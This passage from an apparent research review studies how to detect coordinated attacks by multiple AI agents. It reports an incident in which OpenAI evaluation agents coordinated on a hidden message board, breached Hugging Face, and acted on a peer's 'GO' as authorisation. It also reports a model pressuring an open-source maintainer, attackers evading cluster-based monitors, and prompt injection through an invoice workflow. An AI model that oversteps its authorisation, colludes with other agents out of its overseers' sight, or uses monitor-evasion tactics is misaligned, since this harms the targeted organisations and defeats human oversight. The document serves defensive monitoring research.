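| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stolen credentials | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack and disclosed this the next day |

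The delay from the first message on 12 May was 46 days to the alarm on 27 June and 69 days to the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July. The alarm came two weeks before the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems, and responders had identified both the message board and the evaluation behind it before that break-in. The security tool's warning came in time to prevent the attack, but OpenAI let the run continue.

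OpenAI gives no reason for that decision. An agent in a hacking test has good reason to probe a network, so the port sweep may have looked like part of the test. If so, the responders faced the false-alarm problem, since harmless runs produce much the same alerts as harmful ones. Messages between agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were a better clue, because the task gave those agents no reason to communicate.

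The people who led the July response apparently did not know what their colleagues had seen in May and June. They treated the outage as a break-in, blocked the route the agents had used to gain administrator rights, and rebuilt the store. They saved the old storage first, so the rebuild did not destroy the evidence, but they did not recognise the board or understand its importance. Agents had set up a new board by the afternoon of 8 July, about a day after the evaluations resumed. Some OpenAI staff had detected the first board, so Anderson's statement that OpenAI cleared it without detecting it is true only of the people who cleared it.

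OpenAI concedes in its public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report uses "could" instead of "should", a difference that the critical commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* singles out.

The alarm of 19 July came just over eight days after agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face. Agents had also attacked OpenAI's own systems, and that activity, not the Hugging Face attack, triggered the alarm. OpenAI's staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI discovered its own role. Hugging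 Face had found the address of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation, so each company held part of the evidence linking the attack to OpenAI.

### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to separate security signals from daily noise, and that the correlation between signals revealed the compromise. This is one of the few public cases in which such a method caught a real attack by many agents. The disclosure doesn't give the number of signals, the time of the first alarm or the usual rate of false alarms, so it is hard to learn more from the case.

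The agents extracted the first secrets early on Saturday, 11 July. By the time Hugging Face locked them out on Monday, they had reached several of its internal computer clusters. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests that an alarm may have gone unanswered over the weekend, although the company doesn't say so.

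Hugging Face's later technical timeline, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed them by matching its platform logs with logs it recovered from an outside server that the agents used as a base. This gave it a detailed account of what happened on its systems. But the timeline's summary refers to a single agent that wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had the message board and the agents' reasoning, found about 700 participants and a different main motive. "The agent" may be shorthand, since Hugging Face had earlier written of a swarm of sandboxes. Still, logs from the victim's side are poor evidence of how many agents took part and how they divided the work.

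### Monitors that did not run

OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally stop its models from carrying out dangerous hacking tasks, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. Its chain-of-thought monitors, which search a model's reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct, covered many of its largest training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not the evaluations in this incident. Conventional security monitoring raised the alarms of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July.

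Because monitoring was off, we can't use the incident to estimate the recall of OpenAI's classifiers or chain-of-thought monitors. It does provide evidence about the security tools that were running and how people responded to their alarms.

OpenAI has since applied some of its safeguards to the old records. It claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote so openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' recall for this kind of behaviour, so the old records are a much easier test than a new incident would be. OpenAI also reports no false-positive rate.

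The missing rate matters especially for the classifiers. OpenAI reports that the classifiers would have flagged high-risk ExploitGym outputs as unsafe, but ExploitGym consists of hacking tasks, so they would presumably also have flagged agents that were only doing their assigned tasks. Their alarms might have covered many of the tens of thousands of runs without distinguishing the 1,200 agents on the board. OpenAI also reports, from experiments it calls preliminary, that a separate model that reviews actions needing special permission would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

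An earlier alarm would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. Agents set up the first board of the July runs about 60 hours before the first leak from Hugging Face, so an alert more than a day ahead would have left time to stop them. The alert of 27 June had left two weeks to act. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule may be as important as any improvement in the monitor.

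### Accounts shared between test runs

On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. Anderson describes one episode in which the model pressured the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. He also reports that some agents used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs, and that others created GitHub accounts.

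A monitor of one run could catch the pressure on the maintainer, because the messages are in that run's record. The shared accounts are harder to detect, because a single record might show an agent logging in to GitHub or reading a public repository, which is routine for developers. To recognise coordination, a monitor needs evidence that an agent in another run created the account or wrote the files. This requires listing the outside accounts and repositories that each run uses and comparing the lists. The comparison has to include runs that never overlapped in time, because the account, like the poisoned note in the invoice system's memory, remains after the run that created it has ended.

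The institute ran the tests itself, so it could compare all the runs. An ordinary company whose agents met other agents on a public website might have only its own side of the exchange. The published count covers actions and runs but doesn't show how many of the ten runs were connected. If one run built on what another left behind, the ten are not independent cases, and the 8% of runs with unsanctioned actions is a less certain guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere.

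### The Cooperative AI Foundation's reading

Anderson argues that the three incidents show that safety failed to compose, meaning that a group may lack the good properties of its members or have dangerous abilities that none of them has. GTG-1002 supports this well because the harm lay in how the attackers combined the subtasks. The OpenAI incident supports the claim about abilities. Agents used credentials and techniques that others had posted, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably would not have reached alone.

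It is less clear that the group made the agents behave worse. Anderson concedes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have attracted agents that were misbehaving anyway. OpenAI's figures fit this explanation. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that could do more reasoning were also more likely to reach the board.

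Some evidence does suggest that agents influenced one another. In one exchange that OpenAI published, an agent held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised this was unauthorised. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and went ahead. The first agent had already found the board, so selection alone can't explain why it changed course.

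The group figures are harder to interpret. Participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one of them confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. The messages may have persuaded the newcomers, or the news may have given all the agents a better way to cheat. Comparing them with agents that had equally hopeless tasks but never found the board would help to separate these explanations. However, Wijk and colleagues' main analysis includes only agents that found it.

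Anderson's other main conclusion is that failures correlate across copies of a model. When one copy goes wrong, others in the same situation are likely to do so too, either because they influence each other or because something in their shared surroundings affects them all. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same internal OpenAI model. The start of the boards in July also supports this conclusion. Agents began communicating through the package store, and a few hours later another agent, unaware of this, created the main board. Copies of a model can evidently arrive at the same forbidden solution without persuading one another, so blocking messages between them may not be enough to prevent a shared failure.

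He recommends that the monitor always be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different family, since a copy might fail in the same way. The precaution is sensible, but none of the three incidents tested it. Wijk and colleagues had to do much of their analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They noticed no lies from the model but were not confident that they would have caught them.

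Not every agent joined the attack. OpenAI published messages from agents that refused because the attack was clearly unethical, and it reports that some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. In an analysis published the same day, Anderson wrote that there was no current evidence of agents trying to stop the group. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it, so at most about fifty did not. Their refusals could have served as an early warning, because an agent that explains why it won't join an attack also reveals the attack, but nobody was monitoring those transcripts at the time.

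All these conclusions rest on restricted evidence. Anderson worked from public information and calls his claims about the OpenAI incident somewhat speculative. Wijk and colleagues had much better access, including unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI set the dates covered, and almost everything they reviewed came from 7 July or later. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, six of them close to questions they had already published and one that OpenAI requested. They could not query the main model, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They state that the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

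For detection, the bigger restriction was the inquiry's scope, which excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI is therefore the source of both the account of the missed alarms and the claim that chain-of-thought monitoring would have given more than a day's warning. To check that claim, outsiders would need to run the monitor at a fixed alarm threshold on the July transcripts and a large sample of harmless ones.

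## How can weak signals from many agents be combined into one alarm?

A monitor can give each agent a suspicion score, combine the scores into one number, and raise an alarm when that number is too high. The best way to combine the scores depends on how many agents an attack affects. Adding them works well when an attack changes every agent slightly, but poorly when it changes one agent a lot. In a large system, the monitor must also work out which records belong together before combining scores.

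### Pooled firewall logs

Network defenders were already pooling weak signals in 2001. A firewall logs the connections it refuses, but every site on the internet receives stray probes, so a single administrator can learn very little from a few log entries. DShield, a volunteer project that began in late 2000, collects these logs from many sites. Its first submission program was a one-line script that searched a log and emailed the matches, as its developer recalls in SANS Internet Storm Center's *Happy Birthday DShield*.

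On 22 March 2001, sensors around the world recorded a rise in probes to port 53, which is used to translate internet names into addresses. *It's been 10 years* (Esler, 2009) describes probes from dozens of machines at first, then from hundreds. Within an hour of the first report, several analysts agreed that a global incident was under way. Within three hours of their first notice, an administrator in the Netherlands sent them a copy of the worm responsible, Li0n. They warned 200,000 people fourteen hours after the rise began. *Worm Targeting Linux Could Cause Serious Damage* (Olavsrud, 2001) reports about 49,000 logged scans in two days.

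Esler writes that the attack was obvious only in the regional and global totals. The case shows that records of little use to their owners can be informative when combined. But Esler was writing on the website of the organisation that found the worm, and one success doesn't show how many quieter attacks the pooled logs missed. SANS Internet Storm Center's *ISC History and Overview* says that participants now learn how many other sites their attackers have targeted, which no site could discover from its own log. The tools remove identifying information before they send the logs, which is much harder to do with agents' conversations.

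The analysts could also use port numbers to decide which log entries to add up, because every probe carried one. Agents' messages have no such label, and two fragments of one attack might have no words in common, so a monitor needs another way to group them.

### Twenty agents and one alarm

Suppose for now that the group has already been chosen, and a monitor scores its 20 agents once a day. The agents' scores are independent, and the monitor standardises them so that when an agent is behaving harmlessly, its scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The operator accepts a false alarm for the whole group on 1% of harmless days.

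One option is to give each agent its own alarm. For all 20 alarms to stay silent on 99% of harmless days, each must stay silent on 0.99^(1/20), or 99.95%, of them, which puts each agent's threshold at 3.29. This is the same as raising one alarm when the group's highest score passes 3.29.

Another option is to add the scores. The sum of 20 independent scores has a standard deviation of √20, or 4.47. A threshold of 10.4, which is 2.33 standard deviations, raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless days.

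If an attack raises every agent's score by 0.5, an agent passes the 3.29 threshold only when its ordinary noise is above 2.79, which has a probability of 0.26%. The chance that at least one of 20 agents passes is 1 − 0.9974²⁰, or about 5%. The sum of the scores rises by 20 × 0.5 = 10, which brings its average almost to the sum's own threshold, so it raises the alarm on about 46% of attack days. Under these assumptions, no other way of combining the same scores does better, because the sum ranks days in the same order as the ratio of the scores' probabilities with and without the attack.

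The result reverses if an attack raises one agent's score by 3 and leaves the others alone. That agent passes 3.29 when its noise is above 0.29, so separate alarms catch the attack on about 39% of days. The sum also rises by only 3, which is two-thirds of its standard deviation, so an alarm on the sum catches the attack on about 5% of days. A single alarm on the affected agent would catch it on 75% of days, but the operator would have to know which agent to watch. Separate alarms catch fewer attacks than that because they have to cover all 20 agents.

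When an attack raises m of n agents' scores by δ, the recall of each method is:

sum: Φ(mδ/√n − 2.33)

separate alarms, n = 20: 1 − Φ(3.29 − δ)^m × Φ(3.29)^(n − m)

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve value falls below x.

Both calculations assume independent noise, but agents that run on the same model and read the same invoices tend to have unusual scores on the same days. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the sum rises from 20 to 58, because each of the 20 × 19 ordered pairs adds 0.1. The standard deviation rises to 7.6 and the threshold to 17.7, and the sum catches only about 16% of attacks that raise every score by 0.5. An operator who overlooked the correlation and kept the threshold at 10.4 would have false alarms on about 9% of harmless days instead of 1%.

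Adding more agents has limited benefit because averaging removes only the independent part of the noise, not the part the agents share. With a correlation of 0.1 and a shift of 0.5, recall can't exceed about 23%, even with thousands of agents. Separate alarms are less sensitive to this problem, because 20 alarms with a false-alarm rate of 0.05% each can't produce a group false-alarm rate above 1%, whatever the correlation.

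### Sum, maximum or higher criticism

Attacks often fall between these extremes. Suppose an attack raises the scores of 4 of the 20 agents by 2. A useful rule is to raise an alarm when at least three agents score above 2. When there is no attack, each agent has a 2.3% chance of scoring above 2. If the noise is independent, three or more of the 20 do so on 1.0% of days, which is the same false-alarm rate as the other rules.

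| Attack on 20 agents | Separate alarms | Sum | At least three scores above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 shift by 0.5 | 5% | 46% | 15% |
| 4 shift by 2 | 35% | 30% | 44% |
| 1 shifts by 3 | 39% | 5% | 6% |

The counting rule does best in the middle row, but only because the example sets its cut-off at a suitable level. Higher criticism tries many levels instead of relying on one. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, trace it to a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students. A young psychologist is proud of finding 11 results significant at the 5% level in 250 tests, until a colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results is itself surprisingly large.

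To use this with agents, a monitor converts each score into a p-value, the chance that a harmless agent would score at least as high. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, p₍₁₎ to p₍ₙ₎, and computes:

HC = max over i of √n × (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎ × (1 − p₍ᵢ₎))

The fraction i/n is the share of agents with p-values no higher than p₍ᵢ₎. In harmless operation, this share should be close to p₍ᵢ₎. For each i, the formula calculates how many standard deviations the share is above p₍ᵢ₎, then takes the largest result. There is therefore no need to specify in advance how many agents an attack affects or how strongly it affects them.

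*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) shows when each approach is best for a very large number of scores, n. A sum is close to optimal when more than about √n of the scores shift, and a maximum when fewer than about n^(1/4) do. The paper's sum adds squared scores because the shifts can go up or down. Higher criticism is close to optimal whenever fewer than about √n scores shift, including the range between n^(1/4) and √n, where the other two do badly. For 20 agents, √n is 4.5 and n^(1/4) is 2.1. These thresholds agree with the table, although the theory is not guaranteed to hold for groups this small.

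For large groups, Donoho and Jin give the smallest shift that any test can reliably detect. If a share n^(−β) of the scores shifts by √(2r ln n), detection requires r > β − ½ when β is between ½ and ¾, and r > (1 − √(1 − β))² when β is between ¾ and 1. Higher criticism reaches this limit over the whole range, while a test based on the maximum score always requires r > (1 − √(1 − β))², which is a stricter condition when β is below ¾. With 10,000 scores, 30 of them affected, the smallest detectable shift under these formulas is 1.55 standard deviations for higher criticism and 1.68 for the maximum, a modest difference.

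Higher criticism can lose its advantage in a group of 20 agents. At least one harmless p-value of 0.0005 or lower occurs on 1% of days, and a single p-value of 0.0005 gives a higher criticism value of 9.9. A group false-alarm rate of 1% therefore requires a threshold of about 10. Three agents that each score exactly 2 give a value of only 3.8, so they set off the counting rule but not higher criticism, which at this threshold responds to little besides the highest score. For moderate sample sizes, Donoho and Jin recommend a variant that ignores p-values below 1/n, and they leave open whether their theory describes small samples. In one of their examples, the signal should be detectable in theory, but its expected size is still below the typical alarm level with ten billion scores.

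*Higher criticism* (2014), a critique of the method of the same name, confirms that most of the method's power comes from the single smallest p-value. In a calculation with 1,000 scores, of which about 2% had shifted by 2.5, higher criticism had a power of 68%, compared with 90% for the related modified Berk–Jones test. When about 0.5% had shifted by 4, their powers were 89% and 87%, respectively.

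Correlated noise is another problem. *Cauchy combination test* (2018) compares several tests on groups of 20, 40 and 60 scores and finds that higher criticism loses much of its power as correlation rises. The paper's own test converts each p-value into a number with a heavy-tailed distribution and averages these numbers. It kept its power better at moderate and strong correlations, and its p-value is easy to compute. For a team of agents that share a model, keeping power under correlation may matter more than higher criticism's advantage with independent scores.

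*Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) notes that higher criticism is optimal for many distributions besides the bell curve, but that it is unclear whether this holds when each unit has several measurements. A monitor that scores agents on tone, tool use and timing would have to reduce each agent's scores to one p-value before applying higher criticism.

An operator who doesn't know which kind of attack to expect could run the sum and the separate alarms together, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. With independent noise, the pair would catch at least 37% of the attacks that raise all scores by 0.5 and at least 32% of those that raise one score by 3. These figures are 7 to 9 percentage points below what the better method for each attack achieves alone, but the combination has no blind spot as bad as the 5% in the table.

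### Tests on colluding agents

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, consider how a monitor can detect collusion when it doesn't know which group of agents, if any, is colluding. Twenty agents form 1,048,555 possible groups of two or more. The monitor can look for the group that best fits collusion, or average the evidence over all groups. The researchers know of no test that is best for every group size and signal strength, and in their experiments with four open models, no single rule was best on every task.

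Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, compare several rules at a fixed false-alarm rate. Groups of three to eight agents discussed a decision, and in some groups a hidden subset had instructions to push for the worse option. The monitor scored each agent with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. One of the rules, a scan statistic, compares the mean score of each possible set of suspects with the mean of the rest:

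S = (mean of suspects − mean of others) / √(1/number of suspects + 1/number of others)

Suppose six agents score 2.4, 2.1, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.4. The top agent alone gives S = 1.84, the top two give 2.66, and the top three give 2.16, so the rule selects the top two. For any number of suspects, the best set is the highest scorers, so the monitor only has to sort the scores. But S doesn't change if every agent's score rises by the same amount, so this rule can't detect an attack that affects the whole group equally.

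After the discussion but before the vote, the highest score detected 86% of 1,000 collusion attempts at a false-positive rate of 1%. A scan statistic detected 76%, and another that adds up the evidence from all suspicious agents detected 85%. Combining scores was evidently no better than using the highest one alone.

The likely reason is that the individual scores were already very strong, but Mohsin and Rahman show that this strength is misleading because the probe mostly detected that an agent had received instructions to collude. When they removed the instructions from the context, its AUROC for distinguishing colluders from agents that had refused fell from 1.00 to 0.61. A probe trained on agents' own choices to join or refuse caught only 45% of attempts. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how the rules would perform with weak signals, for which pooling matters most.

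### A monitor that joins evidence from different accounts

If a large provider adds up the suspicion scores of all its customers, it will probably miss a small attack. Suppose an attacker runs 30 conversations alongside 27,200 harmless ones, and each hostile conversation scores, on average, one standard deviation higher than a harmless one. With a group false-alarm rate of 1%, a sum over all the conversations catches the attack only 1.6% of the time, because the random variation in the harmless scores is much larger than the attack's effect on the total. If the monitor could divide the conversations into clusters of 60, with all 30 hostile ones in the same cluster, and add up the scores within each, it would catch the attack about 42% of the time, even with the higher threshold needed to search some 450 clusters.

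Brown and colleagues built their stateful monitor around such clusters, with campaigns like GTG-1002 in mind. The monitor processes every new request as it arrives:

1. A standard monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model converts the same text into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
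3. The monitor compares this vector with the centre of each existing cluster. It assigns the request to the nearest cluster and updates the centre, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
4. It stores the text and score in the cluster's evidence buffer, which drops duplicates and ranks the rest by suspicion.
5. If the new request or the cluster looks suspicious enough, a second language model reads the request together with the most suspicious earlier entries and decides whether to allow or refuse it.

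The embedding serves the same purpose as the port number in DShield. Requests that serve the same hidden goal tend to still share some features after the attacker rewords them, and the monitor uses those features to decide which scores to combine.

A cluster goes to the second model when the sum of its k highest scores passes a threshold and at least k earlier entries are individually suspicious. With k = 1, this rule would be close to using the maximum score, and with k equal to the cluster size, it would use the sum of all scores. An intermediate k suits an attack in which several moderately suspicious requests are mixed with many harmless ones. Brown and colleagues tuned the thresholds on separate data. A new request can also trigger the review on its own if its score is high but below the threshold for immediate refusal.

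The second model, called a cross-context monitor, decides whether to refuse a request. Its instructions are to give more weight to evidence from different sessions than to repetition within one session, and not to refuse a request just because it mentions vulnerabilities. It may refuse when several sessions together show a coherent attack, or when one request contains a concrete harmful step within an already suspicious sequence. The sum only selects cases for review, so a poor sum wastes computing time but doesn't directly block a customer.

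Brown and colleagues give the cost of a request as:

T = O(1) + O(dM + M log M) + q × C

The first term is the computation for the standard monitor's check. It doesn't depend on how much the system has stored, but a language model still has to read every request. In the second term, d is the length of the vector and M is the number of clusters, so dM is the computation needed to compare the request with every cluster centre, and M log M is the computation needed to sort the results. C is the computation the second model uses, and q is 1 if the monitor calls that model and 0 otherwise.

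Searching all N earlier conversations instead would take O(dN) time per request, and reclustering them from scratch would take O(dN²). Comparing a request with 500 cluster centres takes about 1/55 of the work of comparing it with all 27,472 conversations. In the reported tests, about 99% of requests took hardly longer than with the standard monitor, and the delays mainly affected the few requests sent to the second model.

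### How much the stateful monitor gained

For the tests, Brown and colleagues mixed 50 attacks on computer-security exercises into recorded conversations with coding agents and web assistants. They used ten or a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one and repeated the runs five times with new harmless samples. The standard and stateful monitors both used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, as the judge.

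| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The stateful monitor did better at every matched point. The last two rows may be the most useful for an operator who needs high recall, because combining the evidence halved wrongful refusals. The gain at 1.47% is less certain, since a difference of about 11 points among 50 attacks is five or six attacks, and repeating the runs with new harmless traffic doesn't add new attacks.

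In a separate test, the standard monitor caught nearly every attack split up within a single conversation, but it caught the distributed attack only 20% of the time at a false-positive rate low enough to be practical. In the simulated traffic, however, it caught more than half of the campaigns. One refusal is enough for a campaign to count as caught, so if each of ten conversations independently had a 10% chance of detection, the monitor would catch 65% of such campaigns.

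Brown and colleagues conclude that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table doesn't show this clearly, since the comparisons at 10 and 100 use different false-positive rates. The narrowing would make sense, though, because more harmless requests end up in the attacker's clusters and the monitor has more clusters to search.

The stateful monitor also detected attacks sooner. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, its time to detection was 25.4 harmful steps at 85.0% recall, compared with 37.2 steps at 68.3% recall for a standard monitor. Missed campaigns are counted at their full length, so part of this difference comes from the stateful monitor's higher recall. The text breaks off before giving the standard monitor's false-positive rate at 68.3% recall, so the two times may not be directly comparable.

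The measure is called "TTD99" in the text but "TTD90" in a figure caption, and the definition of time to detection explains neither number. They could be percentiles, in which case 25.4 steps would describe a slow detection rather than an average one. The direction of the result is probably sound, but the exact number of steps is too uncertain for an operator to plan a response around.

### Two months of attempts to defeat it

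Six people then spent two months trying to get attacks past successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions, under 1,159 user names. Brown and colleagues let them see the suspicion scores and cluster assignments and let them reset the monitor's memory, which real attackers could not normally do.

The exercise showed that changes in wording could scatter an attack over neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. It also showed that ambiguous but harmless entries could stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false alarms. In response, the team let the monitor draw on several related clusters for each request, removed duplicate entries, and limited the evidence to the most suspicious of those that remained.

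The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which an attacker split a task within one conversation. It also caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which the attacker planted false approvals or classifier results to mislead the second model. In the other 18%, text that the monitor had to read evidently helped mislead it. The paper gives no detection rate for attacks spread over several accounts, which the monitor was designed to catch, so the exercise reveals a weakness but doesn't establish the monitor's recall on those attacks.

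People who try to talk a model out of its safety rules often reuse variants of the same text under different user names. Unexpectedly, the monitor caught them more often as related material accumulated in other sessions. More text within the same conversation helped only at first, which suggests that the gain came from combining sessions, not just from giving the monitor more to read.

Brown and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem. Their method relies on the fragments resembling one another, so an attacker who puts enough effort into disguising the tasks can still hide evidence and complete part of an attack.

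### False alarms among 27,200 harmless conversations

At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor wrongly refuses about 400 of the 27,200 harmless conversations. The stream contains only 272 harmful ones, so even if the monitor refused all of them, about 60% of its refusals would be wrong. Real attacks are probably much rarer. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, the monitor would wrongly refuse about 14,700 in every million, and at most 0.7% of its refusals would be correct.

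The false-positive rate is per conversation, but a regular customer has many conversations. If errors are independent, a customer with 50 conversations has a 52% chance (1 − 0.9853⁵⁰) of at least one wrongful refusal. In practice, errors probably cluster among customers whose work resembles an attack, so most customers are rarely refused but a few find the service very frustrating.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) shows how strongly the false-alarm rate can depend on the kind of work. Its safety classifier wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in one standard test but 26.05% of those in a harder one. If 5% of the 27,200 conversations came from specialists with a rate of 26%, those conversations alone would produce about 350 wrongful refusals. Brown and colleagues drew their harmless traffic largely from software and web tasks, so a provider with many customers in computer security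 should expect more false alarms than they report.

Sending suspicious conversations to a human reviewer would spare customers an automatic refusal, but reviewing 400 false alarms at five minutes each would take about 33 hours. The attack may continue in the meantime.

### Pooling within a company's own team

Brown and colleagues studied accounts at a single provider, so it is an inference that their method would work on a company's own team of agents. The clustering step is least likely to transfer, because agents such as the reader and the payer do different work. But the company's records contain supplier, account and invoice numbers, which the provider lacks. A monitor could use these much as DShield used port numbers, and add up the suspicion scores of all records that concern the same supplier.

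Suppose the reader's note about the new bank account scores 1.4, the checker's approval despite a mismatch scores 1.6, and the payer's first transfer to an unknown account scores 1.3. None of these scores is unusual on its own, since about 5% of harmless records score above 1.6. If the noise in the scores is independent, a threshold of 4.0 on their sum gives a 1% false-alarm rate. These scores add up to 4.3, so the monitor would raise an alarm.

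A genuine change of bank would also raise the same three scores together. If this gives each pair of scores a correlation of 0.5, the threshold rises to 5.7 and the alarm no longer goes off. The scores would then indicate that something had happened to the supplier's account, but not whether it was fraud. A score for evidence from outside the system, such as a phone call to the supplier, could distinguish fraud from a genuine change.

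The company can avoid guessing the correlation by computing the combined score for past harmless cases and setting the threshold from those scores. Mohsin and Rahman use a standard rule. With m harmless cases and a false-alarm rate α, they sort the scores in ascending order and take the one at position (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. For 1,000 cases and a rate of 1%, this is the 991st score. A 1% rate needs at least 99 cases, and a small company may not have that many genuine bank changes on record.

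The guarantee holds only while new harmless cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Mohsin and Rahman found that it failed when they reworded the agents' instructions, and that calibrating on cases with wording the probe hadn't seen in training restored it. A company that edits its orchestrator's instructions or changes the underlying model would therefore need to collect new harmless cases and set the threshold again.

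## How can a monitor trace a compromise as it passes between agents?

A pooled score can show that something odd has happened around a supplier's account, but not where it began or which agents it has reached. To find that out, a monitor needs to know who passed what to whom. An interaction graph built from the traces shows this. Its nodes are agents and tools, including shared memory, and its edges are the messages, calls and data that pass between them.

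### Building the graph

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds the graph in two stages. Before a run, it reads the system's configuration and maps every permitted contact, such as which agents can call which tools. During the run, it records each message and tool call with its time and content. Any contact that occurs during the run but isn't on the map of permitted contacts is an obvious reason for an alarm.

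For tracing, it helps to point each edge in the direction that information travels. When the reader opens an invoice, the reader makes the request, but the information goes from the invoice to the reader. The poisoned batch then produces eight edges:

| Time | From | To | What passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Invoice | Reader | Amount, new account number, injected line |
| 9:01 | Reader | Note in shared memory | "Bank change confirmed", new account number |
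| 9:01 | Reader | Orchestrator | Summary with the new account number |
| 9:02 | Orchestrator | Checker | Instruction to use the updated details |
| 9:03 | Supplier register | Checker | Old account number |
| 9:03 | Note in shared memory | Checker | "Bank change confirmed", new account number |
| 9:04 | Checker | Payer | Approval with the new account number |
| 9:05 | Payer | Bank tool | Payment to the new account |

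He et al. look for anomalies at three levels. A node is anomalous when an agent or tool acts outside its role, for example if the reader calls the bank tool. An edge is anomalous when a message contains content that doesn't belong in that exchange, such as a summary that tells the checker to skip the register. A path is anomalous when its steps are harmful together, even if each one is allowed.

### A path of permitted steps

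All eight edges in the table are permitted, so a monitor that checks them one at a time finds nothing. A monitor can instead start at the payment and follow the account number backwards. The payer got the number from the checker. The checker got it from the note and the orchestrator, since the register still held the old number. The number in both came from the reader, which had copied it from the invoice.

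Every route to the payment therefore starts at the invoice, whereas in a normal payment at least one starts at the supplier register. The monitor could allow an account number to reach the bank tool only if it also came from the register or from a recorded phone call to the supplier. This rule would also delay every genuine change of bank until someone called the supplier, but the company probably wants that.

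A monitor can follow the edges forward from the invoice to see how far the problem has spread. The search must move only forward in time, because a message can't influence anything that happened before it. For events up to 9:05, the search reaches the reader, the note, the orchestrator, the checker, the payer and the bank tool. If another agent reads the note next month, the search will reach that agent too, provided the monitor still has the old edges.

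This trace is easy because an account number stays the same as it moves between agents, but influence often changes form. The reader could write that a supplier's details are "up to date", and the checker could relax its checks without copying any of those words. Hu and Wang's link tracking, for instance, stopped working once they mixed the attack's fragments with ordinary words.

A monitor could instead treat every earlier message as a possible influence on its recipient. In a busy system, almost every agent would then be upstream of every payment, so the trace would no longer narrow the search. A graph also doesn't help when the agents have no recorded contacts, as with the unconnected accounts that Brown and colleagues group by similarity.

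### SentinelAgent and its two case studies

SentinelAgent, the monitor that He and colleagues propose, is an agent that builds the graph while the others work. It uses existing safety classifiers to check nodes for signs such as invented tool calls, and edges for prompt injection. It also compares the run's path with a library of attack paths. If the path matches one, SentinelAgent rechecks the nodes and edges along it with a lower alarm threshold, so evidence that was too weak on its own can trigger an alarm. If the second check finds nothing, a person decides.

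A language model drafts the library from the system's configuration, and security experts correct it. He et al. considered treating every unfamiliar route as a possible attack but expected too many false alarms, so path matching doesn't help against an attack along a route that nobody thought of.

Their first case study is an email assistant with three agents, which classify, summarise and answer messages. In one attack, an email got the answering agent to forward a harmful link to a third person. In the other, a stranger asked what the user was doing, and the agent revealed an entry from the user's calendar. SentinelAgent detected both. He and colleagues give the direct step from the classifier to the answering agent as one sign of an attack, but they acknowledge that the assistant follows the same route when it answers harmless mail. SentinelAgent must therefore have distinguished the attacks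 by checking content.

The second case study uses Magentic-One, a general-purpose agent system from Microsoft. A text file contained instructions to run a script, the orchestrator passed them on, and another agent ran the script, which sent a private file to an outside server. SentinelAgent traced the whole chain. However, the attack was also visible in a single agent's record. In the published trace, the agent that ran the script first warned that it might be unsafe, and a user typed "yes".

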